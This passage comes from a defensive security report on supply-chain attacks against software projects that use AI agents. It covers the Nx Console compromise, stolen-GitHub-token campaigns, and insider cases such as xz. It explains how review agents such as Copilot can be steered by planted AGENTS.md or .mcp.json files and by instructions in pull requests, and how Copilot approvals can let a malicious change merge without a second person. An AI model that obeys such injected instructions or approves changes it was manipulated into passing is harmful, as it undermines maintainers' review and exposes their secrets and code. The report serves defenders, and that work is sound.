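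An agent on that laptop would probably have used the same login token. Nx had advised its developers to keep the token in a password manager, which supplies it only when a command needs it, but could not check whether they did. Hsu reports that the company has since banned direct use of GitHub's command-line program on developers' machines. Such a ban limits both malware and any agent that would otherwise use the developer's login.

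Nobody at Nx noticed the intruder for a week, although the audit log recorded the activity. On May 18 at 12:30 UTC, the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, the company's extension for the VS Code editor. The marketplace recorded the compromised contributor as the publisher. At the time, any core contributor could release a new version without a second person's approval.

How the extension reached the marketplace is less clear. StepSecurity says the attacker published it there directly, while Hsu lists the lack of approval in Nx's publishing pipeline as a root cause. The last use of the stolen GitHub token that Hsu records was on May 16, two days before the release, so the attacker may have used another credential for the upload. StepSecurity also found an unsigned commit that contained malware and a message threatening to wipe data if anyone deleted it within 24 hours. The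 threat was false, and StepSecurity thinks it was meant to delay the clean-up.

A maintainer happened to read the marketplace's routine notice of a new version and realized that nobody had planned a release. The maintainer withdrew the extension about 18 minutes after it became available, as OSV's *CVE-2026-48027* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, confirms. The extension stayed up for 36 minutes on Open VSX, a second extension marketplace, which does not send these notices.

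It is uncertain how many people the malicious version reached. Microsoft's marketplace counted 28 installs, though Hsu suggests that this figure may leave out automatic updates. Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations, but one person can account for many of these by starting an editor repeatedly.

One affected machine belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says that the company detected the compromise on May 18. The attacker claimed to have copied about 3,800 internal repositories, which GitHub said was broadly consistent with its findings. Some of those repositories contained information from customers, such as excerpts from support conversations. GitHub replaced critical secrets over the next day and later replaced the key it uses to sign GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run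 on their own machines.

GitHub does not name the extension in that statement, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies it as Nx Console 18.95.0. GitHub promised a fuller report, which should explain how access to one employee's device led to access to so many repositories.

None of these accounts describes an agent in the attack. Anyone with the Nx contributor's login could already change workflows, and one person could release the extension, so an agent wasn't needed. Ordinary automation mattered more, because automatic updates can deliver a malicious version without a decision by the user, and even 18 minutes is enough time for that to happen.

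On May 19, Nx changed the pipeline for Nx Console to require what Hsu's timeline describes as two-administrator approval. According to the list of changes, the reviewer cannot be the person who triggered the workflow. This separation of duties would stop a thief with one contributor's account from releasing through the pipeline. It does not prevent misuse of a publishing token kept outside the pipeline, because anyone who finds the token can publish without approval. Nx had adopted a similar rule for its main packages after the 2025 attack but had overlooked this repository.

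### What stolen tokens do without an agent

In November 2026, a campaign that Aikido named wfx-loot sent out test pull requests, 10,431 of them to repositories that the submitting account did not own. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the malware ran in at least 1,835 repositories and sent out credentials.

The accounts averaged about 13 repositories each, of which 10.6 belonged to the account and 2.2 to someone else. The malware ran in about 3 percent of the repositories probed, or roughly one for every 2.6 accounts. So an account could reach many more repositories than outsiders could confirm were damaged.

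The test pull requests did no harm themselves. Each came from a branch in the target repository, which only an account with write access can create, so the attacker knew from a successful request that the token worked there. The malware was a script of about 1,500 lines, which the attacker inserted into an existing workflow, set to run during npm package installation, or put in a new workflow on a temporary branch.

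Two other campaigns, the second stage of the 2025 Nx attack and Gheist, had similar averages. Wiz tracked Gheist from September 2026, and Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes it. Gheist's tool took a stolen token, found every repository the token could open and planted a workflow in each.

| Campaign | Accounts | What the attacker reached | Average per account |
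|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, second stage | At least 480 | Over 6,700 private repositories made public | 14 |
| Gheist | Over 850 | Over 13,500 planted branches | 16 |
| wfx-loot | 4,837 | 61,764 public repositories probed | 13 |

The counts measure different things, and a few accounts with hundreds of repositories can raise an average. Even so, a simple script using a stolen developer account seems to reach a dozen or more repositories. The colleague in the invented project has write access to only 3, which is below that average.

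The true reach is probably higher, because the wfx-loot count covers only public repositories. In the 2025 GhostAction campaign, GitGuardian traced one compromised user's malicious commits to at least 5 public repositories and an estimated 10 private ones, besides the project where the investigation began. If that ratio were typical, a public count would miss most of the repositories an account reached, but one user is far too small a sample to show that it is.

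An attacker can also use a token exposed in one project to attack another. According to the retrospective survey, a flaw in a different project exposed a maintainer's token that had permissions in the organization behind Rspack, a JavaScript build tool. The attack on Rspack therefore began in a workflow outside Rspack's own repository.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*, Wiz traced Gheist's tokens to earlier supply-chain attacks and to infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from a computer. The origin of the wfx-loot tokens is only partly known. Some came from Fly.io's app, and accounts that GhostAction attacked in October were more likely to appear in wfx-loot, though Aikido thinks different attackers were responsible. The wfx-loot attacker inserted the new malware into the workflow that GhostAction had left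 behind in more than 100 repositories.

Gheist also shows that a platform can limit the damage from stolen tokens. Since July 28, 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Every public Gheist run that Wiz examined was still waiting for approval, so none had leaked anything. It is unclear why the attacker did not use the stolen accounts to approve the runs, but GitHub may require more than a token for approval.

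The hold does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, where Wiz saw the planted workflows finish. Each workflow printed the repository's secrets into its own log in an encoded form that GitHub's masking did not recognize. The attacker downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later. Because the attacker took the secrets through GitHub's normal interface, monitoring for connections to unknown servers would not have detected the theft.

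The hold also did not stop wfx-loot in at least 1,835 public repositories. That attacker sometimes changed existing workflows instead of adding new ones. GitHub's system may be less likely to flag these changes, but this is a guess.

The wfx-loot script took steps that people might expect to need an intelligent operator. Help Net Security reports that it used stolen keys to enter cloud accounts and created new long-lived keys. In Amazon's cloud service, it rewrote a permission rule to accept any Amazon account. In Microsoft's, it added a form of access that still works after the owner replaces every token. Replacing only the stolen secrets therefore leaves the attacker a way back in.

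The script also forged passing results for status checks, the automated checks that a project can require before anyone merges a change. If a project treats an AI review as a required check, a thief whose stolen token can set the result of that check does not need to deceive the reviewing agent.

Ordinary automatic publishing spread the malware further, into a release of a PHP package and releases of a Go module. The Go releases contained it only in a workflow file that Go does not run. At least 50 of the compromised users appear to publish packages.

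Agents seem to have been involved in wfx-loot only as a source of valuable keys. The script looked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot tokens, among other things. A thief can use such a key to run the victim's AI service at the victim's expense, but the key alone does not give access to the victim's code.

### What agents added in each case

| Case | Way in | Credentials that did the damage | Part played by agents | What agents added |
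|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Commands in a pull-request title | Nx's npm token, then developers' GitHub tokens | Searched victims' disks | Fewer than 100 valid secrets and no new permissions |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably an injected issue | An npm token that Cline believed it had revoked | Gave outsiders a shell on the runner | Probably the whole route from outsider to publishing secret |
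| TanStack, Nx Console and GitHub, May 2026 | A pwn request, then malware on two people's machines | A short-lived publishing credential, then a contributor's login | None reported | Nothing known |
| Gheist, autumn 2026 | Tokens from earlier thefts | The same tokens, then repository secrets | None reported | Nothing known |
| wfx-loot, November 2026 | Stolen tokens, only partly traced | The same tokens, then workflow secrets and cloud keys | None reported | Nothing known |

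These incidents fit the reach model, in which an agent helps most when the attacker starts with the least access. Cline's attacker apparently started with no access, and the attack depended on the agent. The attackers who already had a developer's token either didn't use agents or gained little from them. However, five cases are too few to confirm the model, and Cline's is the only one in which an agent seems to have given the attacker new permissions.

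No case in the table matches the most worrying scenario for stolen accounts under the reach model, in which a thief with a trusted but limited account posts a comment and a shared agent with wider permissions acts on it.

Attacks that use a stolen account to exploit a project's agent may be absent from known incidents because thieves do not need them. Each account gives access to about a dozen repositories, and thousands of accounts are for sale or already stolen, so running a script that works the same way everywhere takes less effort than studying one project's agent. This explanation is weaker for an attacker who is targeting a particular company, because that attacker may have only one account, with the wrong permissions, and good reason to look for an agent that has the right ones.

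Another possibility is that such attacks happen and investigators miss them. Nx did not notice a week of activity in its own audit log, even though the attacker was deleting workflow runs at the time. If an attacker steers an agent through a comment, the harmful action may come from the agent's usual account at a usual time, and the comment may be gone by the time somebody looks.

Investigators found wfx-loot largely because it was run carelessly. Tens of thousands of pull requests had the same title, and 92 percent were still open when Aikido counted them. The script also has settings for private repositories, so Help Net Security suggests that it may be running where outside researchers cannot see it. A thief who used one agent in one private repository would leave no public trace, so known cases heavily over-represent campaigns that leave identical, public traces.

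The companies that write these reports also have a stake in how serious the attacks appear. Aikido, Wiz and StepSecurity sell products that detect such attacks, so they have a reason to emphasize the scale, while victims have a reason to play it down. Cline describes the effect on its users as low, and readers have to rely largely on its own comparison of its releases. But Cline also admitted that it had ignored a warning for weeks and deleted the wrong token, and Nx admitted that it had failed to apply its own rule. A company trying only to protect its reputation would probably have left those details out.

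Figures in early reports may be unreliable. The count of confirmed wfx-loot runs rose from 1,835 to about 1,970 in Cybernews' report, which also gives about 66,500 test pull requests. Hsu's post-mortem says the attacker used the stolen token for about five days and four hours, but its timestamps add up to a little over four days. These discrepancies do not change the conclusions here, but they show that the companies wrote these accounts quickly.

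The largest difficulty in judging how much an agent contributed to an incident is that nobody can rerun the incident without it. Wiz's opinion that ordinary code would have served the Nx attacker better is plausible but untested. A laboratory could test it by running an agent and a fixed script on identical copies of developer machines and counting the valid secrets each finds. The comparison would be harder for Cline, because the agent itself gave strangers access to a shell, and nobody knows whether the same attacker would have found another way in without it.

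## Malicious insiders and contributors who earn trust before abusing it

Defenders may catch a thief using a stolen token because of an unfamiliar internet address, activity at an odd hour, or a change that the account's owner doesn't remember making. A malicious insider is harder to spot because they work from their own account, on their usual machine, and make changes that look like their normal job. A second login factor doesn't stop them either, since it only confirms that the account's owner is logging in.

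### Developers hired under false names

Some of the best-documented insiders are remote programmers from North Korea who use stolen identities to get jobs at foreign companies. A careful employer might catch them during hiring, but once it hires them, it authorizes their access.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes an operation that used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies between about 2021 and October 2024. Accomplices in the United States kept the companies' laptops at home and attached switches that let workers abroad operate them. A check of the device or its location would probably have found the company's own laptop in a plausible American home. In April 2026, a court sentenced two accomplices to 108 and 92 months in prison.

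Even theft can look like routine work. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) reports that North Korean IT workers copied company repositories to their own accounts, and notes that this is "not uncommon among software developers". Some later demanded a ransom for the code. The FBI lists several logins to one account from different countries within a short time as a warning sign, but an ordinary employee who turns malicious wouldn't produce this pattern.

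According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four North Koreans Charged in Nearly $1 Million Cryptocurrency Theft Scheme*, an Atlanta blockchain company hired Kim Kwang Jin as a developer in about December 2020, under a stolen identity. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that the founder gave him fairly minor tasks at first. Later projects gave him access to the company's cryptocurrency. In March 2022, about 15 months after joining, he allegedly changed the source code of two smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency under fixed rules) and took about $740,000.

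Prosecutors say that another defendant, Jong Pong Ju, stole about $175,000 from a Serbian company in February 2022. The company had also hired a "Peter Xiao", allegedly another member of the group, on Jong's recommendation. No court has tested these charges, and prosecutors don't say that an AI agent was involved in either theft.

### Two years of useful work on xz

The standard example in open-source software is the attack on xz Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems use. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, earned access by doing useful work rather than by being hired. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the main steps.

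| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 29, 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| February 7, 2022 | The maintainer, Lasse Collin, merges a first commit from Jia Tan |
| April to June 2022 | Two other names send emails complaining about slow progress and pressing for a new maintainer |
| December 30, 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly, and so has write access by this date |
| March 18, 2023 | Jia Tan prepares a release for the first time |
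| July 7, 2023 | Jia Tan turns off, in Google's automated testing of xz, a feature that the backdoor later uses |
| February 23, 2024 | Jia Tan adds the hidden backdoor to the repository |
| February 24, 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0, which activates it |
| March 29, 2024 | Andres Freund reveals the backdoor publicly |

Jia Tan took about 14 months to gain write access to xz and then waited almost 14 more before using it for the attack. Emails complaining to Collin, the xz maintainer, probably helped Jia Tan gain that access. Collin had replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Many of the addresses behind the complaints appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker or an accomplice probably invented the senders.

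Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor's code in binary test files, which reviewers rarely examine because there is no readable source to compare them with. The script that activated the code was only in the downloadable release archive, so a reviewer could have read every script in the repository without finding it. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on affected systems without logging in.

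In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes discovering the attack after noticing that remote logins used too much processing power on a few computers running a development version of Debian Linux. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. Freund, who was "not a security researcher", traced the delay to xz and at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy. By then xz 5.6.0 had been public for 34 days, though mostly in pre-release versions of Linux.

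Freund also considered whether someone had taken over Jia Tan's computer. That seemed less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists, but the account's records alone could not settle the question.

Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, notes that Jia Tan's account merged the backdoored version itself. Requiring a second person's approval would have made this harder, but only for the files in the repository. A second reviewer can also miss things. On February 28, 2024, a change with a subtle typo disabled a protective feature of xz, and the record lists Collin as the committer. He may have overlooked the typo, although Jia Tan could have forged the record.

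### Reputations built with AI

People were already inflating their standing on GitHub before AI agents could do it for them. Gooding (2024), in *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*, reports that the Open Source Security Foundation warned about users doing this by interacting with issues and pull requests that were already closed. A maintainer who looks closely can see that such activity contributes nothing, but working code submitted by an agent is harder to dismiss.

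In February 2026, the security company Socket reported on an account called Kai Gritun, which was apparently run by an AI agent. According to a CSO Online article copied on longform.social, the account advertised paid help with OpenClaw, the agent program that the unauthorized Cline release installed. Socket suspected the account was generating activity to look trustworthy. Its contributions were harmless, passed human review and improved the projects, so its motive may have been only to advertise.

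*An AI agent submitted code to Fedora* (2026), a personal blog post, describes an agent that got code merged within a week into the installer of Fedora, a version of Linux. It argues that preparing an attack like the one on xz now takes "a long weekend". The story should be treated as unconfirmed. Even if it is true, the comparison with xz goes too far, because getting a change merged is much easier than getting write access. In the xz attack, Jia Tan's first merge took about three months, and write access took nearly a year longer.

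An article quoted by LWN, a Linux news site, argues that volunteer maintainers have no realistic way to tell whether a helpful contributor is a persona generated by a language model. This is an opinion, but keeping up fake personas is probably the part of the xz attack that AI makes easiest. One person could run many fake contributors like Jia Tan at once, along with the invented users who pressure maintainers, and would need only one tired maintainer to give in. The attacker would still have to wait for that maintainer to hand over access.

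### What an agent adds for someone already inside

None of the insiders described above steered an agent in a software pipeline. The features below are documented, but how an insider would exploit them is inferred.

An insider could benefit most clearly from a shared agent that has more access than they do. Insiders would find it easier than outsiders to use that access, because they may know which agents the company runs and what each can access. Kim allegedly had to wait for an assignment that gave him access to the company's funds. He might not have had to wait if he could have used an agent that already had such access.

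An agent can make it unclear who was responsible for a change, even when the log correctly names both the agent and the person who started it. Suppose a developer starts Copilot and it writes a harmful line of code. The developer may have asked for the line, Copilot may have followed an instruction hidden in a stranger's comment, or Copilot may have made a mistake. The log entry would look the same in each case, so an insider could blame the agent, and an honest developer could be suspected when an outsider had injected the instruction.

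To tell these cases apart, investigators need a record of what the person asked and what the agent read. GitHub's session logs for Copilot reviews provide part of that record by showing which tools Copilot called. The name on a commit is much weaker evidence because whoever makes the commit can usually enter any name. The attacker in the Nx repository imitated a trusted bot this way.

A good record of agent use may deter insiders from using agents at all, because asking an agent to plant a flaw may leave written evidence of intent that editing the file by hand would not.

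Instructions that an insider plants in an agent configuration file remain there after the insider's account is closed. Copilot's reviewer loads instructions from files including AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md. Most models in the GitInject experiments obeyed planted files of this kind. Once a colleague merges one into the default branch, every branch that developers later create from it will contain the file, so it can affect reviews of everyone's work.

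The xz attack included a similar step. Jia Tan's change to the automated tests in July 2023 had a plausible technical reason and may have been innocent, but it also helped prepare for the backdoor. A note to the AI reviewer that another team handles a certain kind of check could look just as routine and sit in the file for months before the insider submits the flaw it is meant to hide.

### Two-person review when one of the two is an agent

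The usual defense against insiders is two-person review, in which nobody can change protected code without another person's agreement. A widely used version appears in *Source*, part of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that grades how well an organization protects its software. SLSA's highest level for source code, Level 4, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change in a protected branch. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

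SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. An AI review therefore can't count as the second person's agreement, however good it is. The agreement must also cover the final version, so if the author changes the code after the review, someone has to review it again.

As its one exception, SLSA lets an organization allow a "trusted robot" to merge changes without two people's agreement, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. Some projects do this for programs that update dependencies. SLSA does not specifically address language models, but an agent that takes instructions from a file any developer can edit seems a poor fit for this exception.

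GitHub leaves more of the choice to its customers. It offers one Copilot agent that writes changes and another that reviews them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a repository requires approvals, "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count" toward the required number. An earlier version said more explicitly that the person who asked Copilot for the change may approve it, but someone else must approve it too. This closes the simplest loophole, where a developer has an agent write a malicious change and then approves it as if a colleague had written it.

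AI approvals give malicious insiders another opportunity. By default, Copilot's reviewer only leaves a comment, which doesn't count as an approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview on September 1 that lets administrators change this. Once they turn it on, according to GitHub, Copilot's approval satisfies the requirement for an approval "the same way a teammate's approval would".

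The table shows which approvals count in a repository that requires one. The last row is an inference, because GitHub's rule about requesters refers specifically to Copilot.

| Who writes the change | Who approves it | Does the approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, at the colleague's request | The colleague | No |
| Copilot, at the colleague's request | Another authorized reviewer | Yes |
| The colleague | Copilot, with default settings | No |
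| The colleague | Copilot, with approvals turned on | Yes |
| Copilot, at the colleague's request | Copilot, with approvals turned on | Not specified by GitHub |
| A separate bot, at the colleague's request | The colleague | Probably |

With Copilot approvals turned on, the colleague can write a malicious change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without another person looking at it. The flaw would still have to get past Copilot, but Copilot takes its instructions from the branch under review rather than the default branch, so the colleague can rewrite those instructions in the same pull request. GitHub designed it this way so that developers could test new instructions before merging them.

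The colleague could also rehearse the argument for the change, as Alexopoulos et al. did with other AI reviewers. Copilot may be more or less resistant than those reviewers.

Copilot doesn't review some files, including package.json and other files that list a project's dependencies. An insider could add a malicious package to one of these lists without changing any file that Copilot reviews. GitHub does not specify whether Copilot would still approve the pull request.

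It is also unclear whether one Copilot agent's approval can count for a change the other wrote. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by Copilot. If the reviewer's approval counts, the colleague could get a change merged without any human approval. Administrators should test this in their own repositories before turning approvals on.

Giving an agent its own bot account produces the clearest logs but can weaken two-person review. If the agent uses a colleague's token, GitHub treats the colleague as the author, and authors can't approve their own pull requests. If the agent has its own account, GitHub treats the bot as the author, so the colleague can approve a change they asked the agent to make. A project can fix this by recording who asked for each change and refusing to count that person's approval, as GitHub does for Copilot.

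GitHub's settings limit Copilot's approval in two useful ways. The approval lapses when someone pushes new commits, which matches SLSA's rule about the final version. Administrators can also choose which files Copilot may approve, and they should exclude source code, workflows, dependency lists and agent configuration files. A project that wants Copilot's approval to count more widely could require two approvals instead of one. The colleague's own change would then need approval from at least one other person, but a change written by a separate bot might still pass with only the colleague's approval and Copilot's.

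Merging needs a person's consent, and by default so does running workflows on changes that Copilot pushes. Someone must first inspect the changes and click a button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes this step. The setting makes little difference to an insider, because an account with write access can normally start workflows anyway.

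Even two real people may be working together, as the alleged hiring of "Peter Xiao" illustrates. Two-person review works less well if an insider can help choose the second person.

### Why cases involving agents might not come to light

The cases above became public because money disappeared, prosecutors brought charges or a flaw appeared in software anyone could inspect. If an insider steers an agent in a private repository, the misuse might not become public in any of these ways. A company that finds out may dismiss the employee quietly, especially if publicity would reveal that its agent had excessive permissions.

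Prosecutions are also slow. The theft in Atlanta allegedly took place in March 2022, and the indictment followed in June 2025. At that pace, a crime committed in 2026 would not become public until 2029.

Some insider attacks may never be recognized. When an agent does something harmful, the obvious explanations are a mistake or a prompt injection by an outsider, so a company may correct the agent's settings without asking whether the employee who started the agent intended the harm.

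## Whether all pull-request content should be treated as untrusted

The common advice to treat every pull request as untrusted can mean two different rules. The first lets an agent read a stranger's text but forbids it to follow instructions there. The second keeps the text away from any agent whose permissions an attacker could misuse. Suppose the newcomer in the invented project writes a description telling the review agent to call the change safe. Under the first rule, the agent reads the description and reviews the code anyway, while under the second it never receives the description.

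The rule against obeying instructions in untrusted text relies on the model to comply, and in live experiments some models followed a stranger's instructions. Ordinary software can enforce the rule against reading such text, because it only has to check who wrote the text and what the agent can do. But a review agent can't do its job without reading pull requests.

Microsoft suggests that an agent's system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs it) list every kind of text the agent reads and label each one "untrusted user input". It expects this wording to stop only simple attacks, so for stronger protection it relies on its rule against combining untrusted input, sensitive access and the ability to change things.

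### What each part of a pull request does to an agent

| Part | How it usually reaches the agent | What it is to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | The workflow copies them into the prompt, or the agent fetches them | Data |
| Branch name | Scripts in the workflow use it | Data, but a careless script can run it as a command |
| Commit messages | The agent reads them with the history | Data |
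| Changed code, documents and images | The agent opens the files | Data |
| Agent configuration files | The agent's software loads them at the start | Instructions |
| Tool settings | The agent's software starts the programs they name | Commands to the runner |
| Comments | The workflow copies them into the prompt, or the agent fetches them | Data, except a permitted person's request to the agent |

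"Data" here describes what the designers intend, since the model itself receives everything as one stream of text.

Some parts of a pull request are easier for people to notice than others. OpenAI's *Security*, the guidance for its Codex action, notes that a title is usually visible, whereas a description can hide text in an HTML comment, which the web page does not display. Commit messages are visible, but reviewers often skip them. Screenshots can also contain instructions.

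Vendors try to remove hidden text before the model sees it. According to Anthropic's *Security*, the company's action strips HTML comments, invisible characters and the alternative text of images, among other things. Anthropic warns that new ways of hiding text may emerge and recommends that someone review the raw text of outside contributions first. The filters mostly help that reviewer, because they bring what the reviewer sees closer to what the agent reads, but they don't remove instructions written in visible text.

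A branch name is dangerous mainly to scripts. If a workflow inserts the name directly into a shell command, the shell can run text in the name as code, as it could with pull-request titles at Nx. OpenAI recommends passing the name to the script as a separate variable. The changed code is harder to sanitize because its comments and documentation can contain instructions to the agent, and filtering out comments and documentation would alter the work under review.

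As the experiments showed, configuration files get their authority from the agent's software. Some do more than instruct the model. NIST's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* describes a flaw in how Anthropic's action handled `.mcp.json`, a file that lists MCP servers for the agent to use. Before version 1.0.74, the action read this file from the pull request's branch and enabled every server on the list. Once a maintainer or an automatic trigger started the agent, anyone who had opened a pull request with a malicious list could run code on the runner and take the workflow's secrets without having to fool the model.

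Anthropic fixed this by restoring `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` folder from the base branch, which the change would merge into. A project's CLAUDE.md usually sits outside that folder, so the fix may not cover it.

GitHub has moved away from treating all pull-request content as untrusted. On July 17, it announced in *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) that Copilot's reviewer now takes its instruction files from the branch under review instead of the base branch. An insider could exploit this rule. The change also covers agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. The announcement doesn't mention forks, so it is unclear whether an outsider's pull request can influence the reviewer in the same way.

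OpenAI classes an AGENTS.md file from a pull request as untrusted. However, the sample review workflow in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* fetches the code as it would look after the merge and reads the agent's main prompt from a file in that code, so a pull request that edits the file would change the prompt. An outsider normally can't exploit this, because pull requests from forks don't get the OpenAI key under the sample's trigger, but a thief using a colleague's account could.

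### Why a trusted author's text may still be unsafe

The argument for distrusting everyone's text starts from stolen accounts and malicious insiders, whose comments pass any check of who wrote them.

Honest people can also pass on an attack. A maintainer might paste a customer's email, an error log or a stranger's suggested fix into a comment. The pasted text then appears under the maintainer's name, and a filter that checks authors will let it through.

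Some kinds of trusted status also take little effort to gain. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, criticizes a GitHub setting that requires approval only for a contributor's first workflow runs. An attacker can submit a typo fix to gain trust, and workflows on the attacker's later pull requests then run without approval.

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows to treat the agent itself as untrusted too. Its threat model assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. A project that starts from this assumption only has to decide what the agent could do at worst, rather than work out whose text is dangerous.

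Anthropic gives Claude Code users the stricter advice to "avoid piping untrusted content directly to Claude". Taken literally, this would stop any agent from reviewing an outsider's work, but Anthropic's own GitHub action does this whenever a maintainer asks. The advice makes more sense for an agent running on a laptop with the developer's credentials than for a review agent with few permissions.

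### Why somebody has to be able to give orders

Microsoft suggests telling the agent, in its system prompt, never to treat anything inside a comment as an instruction. Yet maintainers often start an agent by writing a comment, such as a request to fix a failing test. An agent that followed Microsoft's wording strictly would have to ignore these requests. A rule that all pull-request content is untrusted therefore needs at least one exception, and the disagreement is largely about how wide to make it.

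Most vendors make the exception with a caller gate. Copilot's coding agent, which GitHub calls the cloud agent, runs only for people with write access, a gate much like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions. GitHub goes further by hiding comments from people without write access from this agent. Event-driven automations that use the agent also ignore events from people without write access unless the project opts in. This restriction suits an agent that writes code, because it can usually work without outsiders' comments.

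Withholding all untrusted content from a review agent would defeat its purpose, because its most useful work is probably on contributions from people the maintainers don't know. GitHub's integrity filter has already stopped one agent from reading a new issue it was supposed to sort. Anthropic leaves the decision to filter to each project, which can list the people whose comments its agent receives.

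Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* sorts workflows by the data they handle. It treats input from "high-trust collaborators" as fully trusted, and issues and pull requests from non-collaborators as untrusted. For workflows that handle untrusted data, Google recommends minimal permissions and only a few tools for listing, reading and searching files. It also prefers that a maintainer start each review and that reviews not run on forks. Of the five companies, Google relies most openly on authorship as a sign that text is safe, so an attacker who steals a trusted collaborator's account can submit text that is treated as safe.

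Google also changed Gemini CLI so that unattended runs load configuration files only if the workflow has declared the folder trusted, according to *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, the security company Mondoo's copy of the advisory. But Google tells developers who handle untrusted data to declare the folder trusted too, once they have restricted the workflow. If that workflow has fetched a stranger's branch, it may still load the stranger's settings.

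Restricting who can start an agent doesn't make the text it reads safe. In an example from OpenAI, maintainers start Codex by adding a label to an outsider's issue. The label shows that a maintainer wanted the agent to run, but the issue may still contain an attack. Outsiders may also be able to get around the restriction. Anthropic warns that its action does not check whether the bots on a project's allowed list have write access. If a public project allows all bots, an outsider may be able to start the agent through their own app, with a prompt the app controls.

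### Reading everything and obeying only the protected branch

A middle position is to keep the review service without trusting authors. The agent reads the whole pull request as data, whoever wrote it, and takes its instructions and settings only from the protected branch, which nobody can change without meeting the project's rules. The agent holds no secrets, and a separate step that has the permissions but no language model checks what the agent proposes before carrying it out.

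Treating all pull-request content as untrusted makes the agent less convenient to use. A maintainer can still start a review with a comment, but the agent takes its task from a file in the protected branch, not from the comment. For an unusual task, the maintainer has to change that file or use another agent that restricts who can call it and has other limits.

For workflows that run with the project's secrets, Anthropic recommends keeping instructions separate from data. The workflow fetches the base branch into the main folder, from which the agent's software loads its settings, and puts the pull request's files in a subfolder that the agent may read. Anthropic's simpler base action doesn't restore the project's configuration or check who started the run, so projects that use it must add these protections themselves.

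Some projects instead separate data from instructions in the prompt. The *gemini invoke* workflow from Flutter, an app-building toolkit, tells Google's agent to put delimiters around anything it reads from a file. Because the model itself has to add the delimiters and treat the enclosed text as data, this is only another way of telling it not to obey instructions in what it reads. Choi and colleagues showed that attackers can imitate such delimiters.

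Keeping secrets from the agent requires more than leaving out the publishing token, because the agent normally needs one key to call its model and another to read from GitHub. GitHub's Agentic Workflows runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment on the runner. A proxy outside the container holds the model key and forwards the agent's requests, and a gateway, also outside, holds the GitHub key. This should block the model-key thefts that worked in the experiments, because the agent's environment contains no key to steal.

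The agent still needs compilers and other programs from the runner. GitHub therefore gives it read-only access to the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The protection depends on GitHub covering the right folders.

A project that can't remove a token entirely can still limit how long it lasts. For workflows that strangers can start, Anthropic advises using the token GitHub creates for each job, which expires before the next run. An attacker might recover a permanent token in fragments over several runs.

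GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes the separate writing step that GitHub uses for its workflow agents. The agent proposes each change through a tool such as "add comment". A gateway with no access to GitHub's interface checks the form of the request before recording it. The writing job later removes suspicious links and other risky content, and rejects any request that exceeds the project's limits.

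The project's owner decides which kinds of change the agent may propose and how many. By default, the writing job takes the target from GitHub's record of what started the run. If the newcomer's pull request leads the agent to try to comment on somebody else's pull request, the job ignores the agent's choice of target or rejects the agent's request. The agent can choose its own target only if the owner has allowed any target.

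Limiting a token's permissions does not block every attack, as the poisoned cache at Cline showed. The specification separates the agent's memory from earlier runs by how much the project trusts each run's input, so a run that reads strangers' text can't leave files for a more trusted one. The owner still has to keep ordinary build caches out of release workflows.

OpenAI's examples use a simpler separation, in which a second job posts Codex's final message as a comment. In *codex action*, the second job has write permissions for this purpose. The example in *Codex GitHub Action* also lets the agent's own job write to pull requests, which weakens the separation. OpenAI advises running Codex as the last step of its job because the agent could leave a program running or alter files that a later step uses.

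### The invented project's agent, rebuilt

Suppose the maintainer of the invoice library rebuilds the review agent on this plan. For each pull request, the agent gets read-only access to one repository and takes its instructions from the default branch, which nobody can change without a second person's approval. The agent may propose one comment on the pull request that triggered it. A separate job posts the comment using the token that GitHub creates for that job.

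The newcomer opens a pull request with a misleading description and a planted AGENTS.md. The agent's software doesn't treat the planted file as instructions, although the agent can read it as one of the changed files. The description may still mislead the model. If it does, the agent has no secret to reveal, and a request to open a new pull request or comment elsewhere fails. Because the agent can't write to any repository, the number of repositories the newcomer can reach through it falls from 40 to 0.

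The newcomer can still get a comment that wrongly calls the change safe and make the project pay for pointless reviews. OpenAI warns that strangers may use an open workflow to get free work from the model. Limiting runs would reduce the cost.

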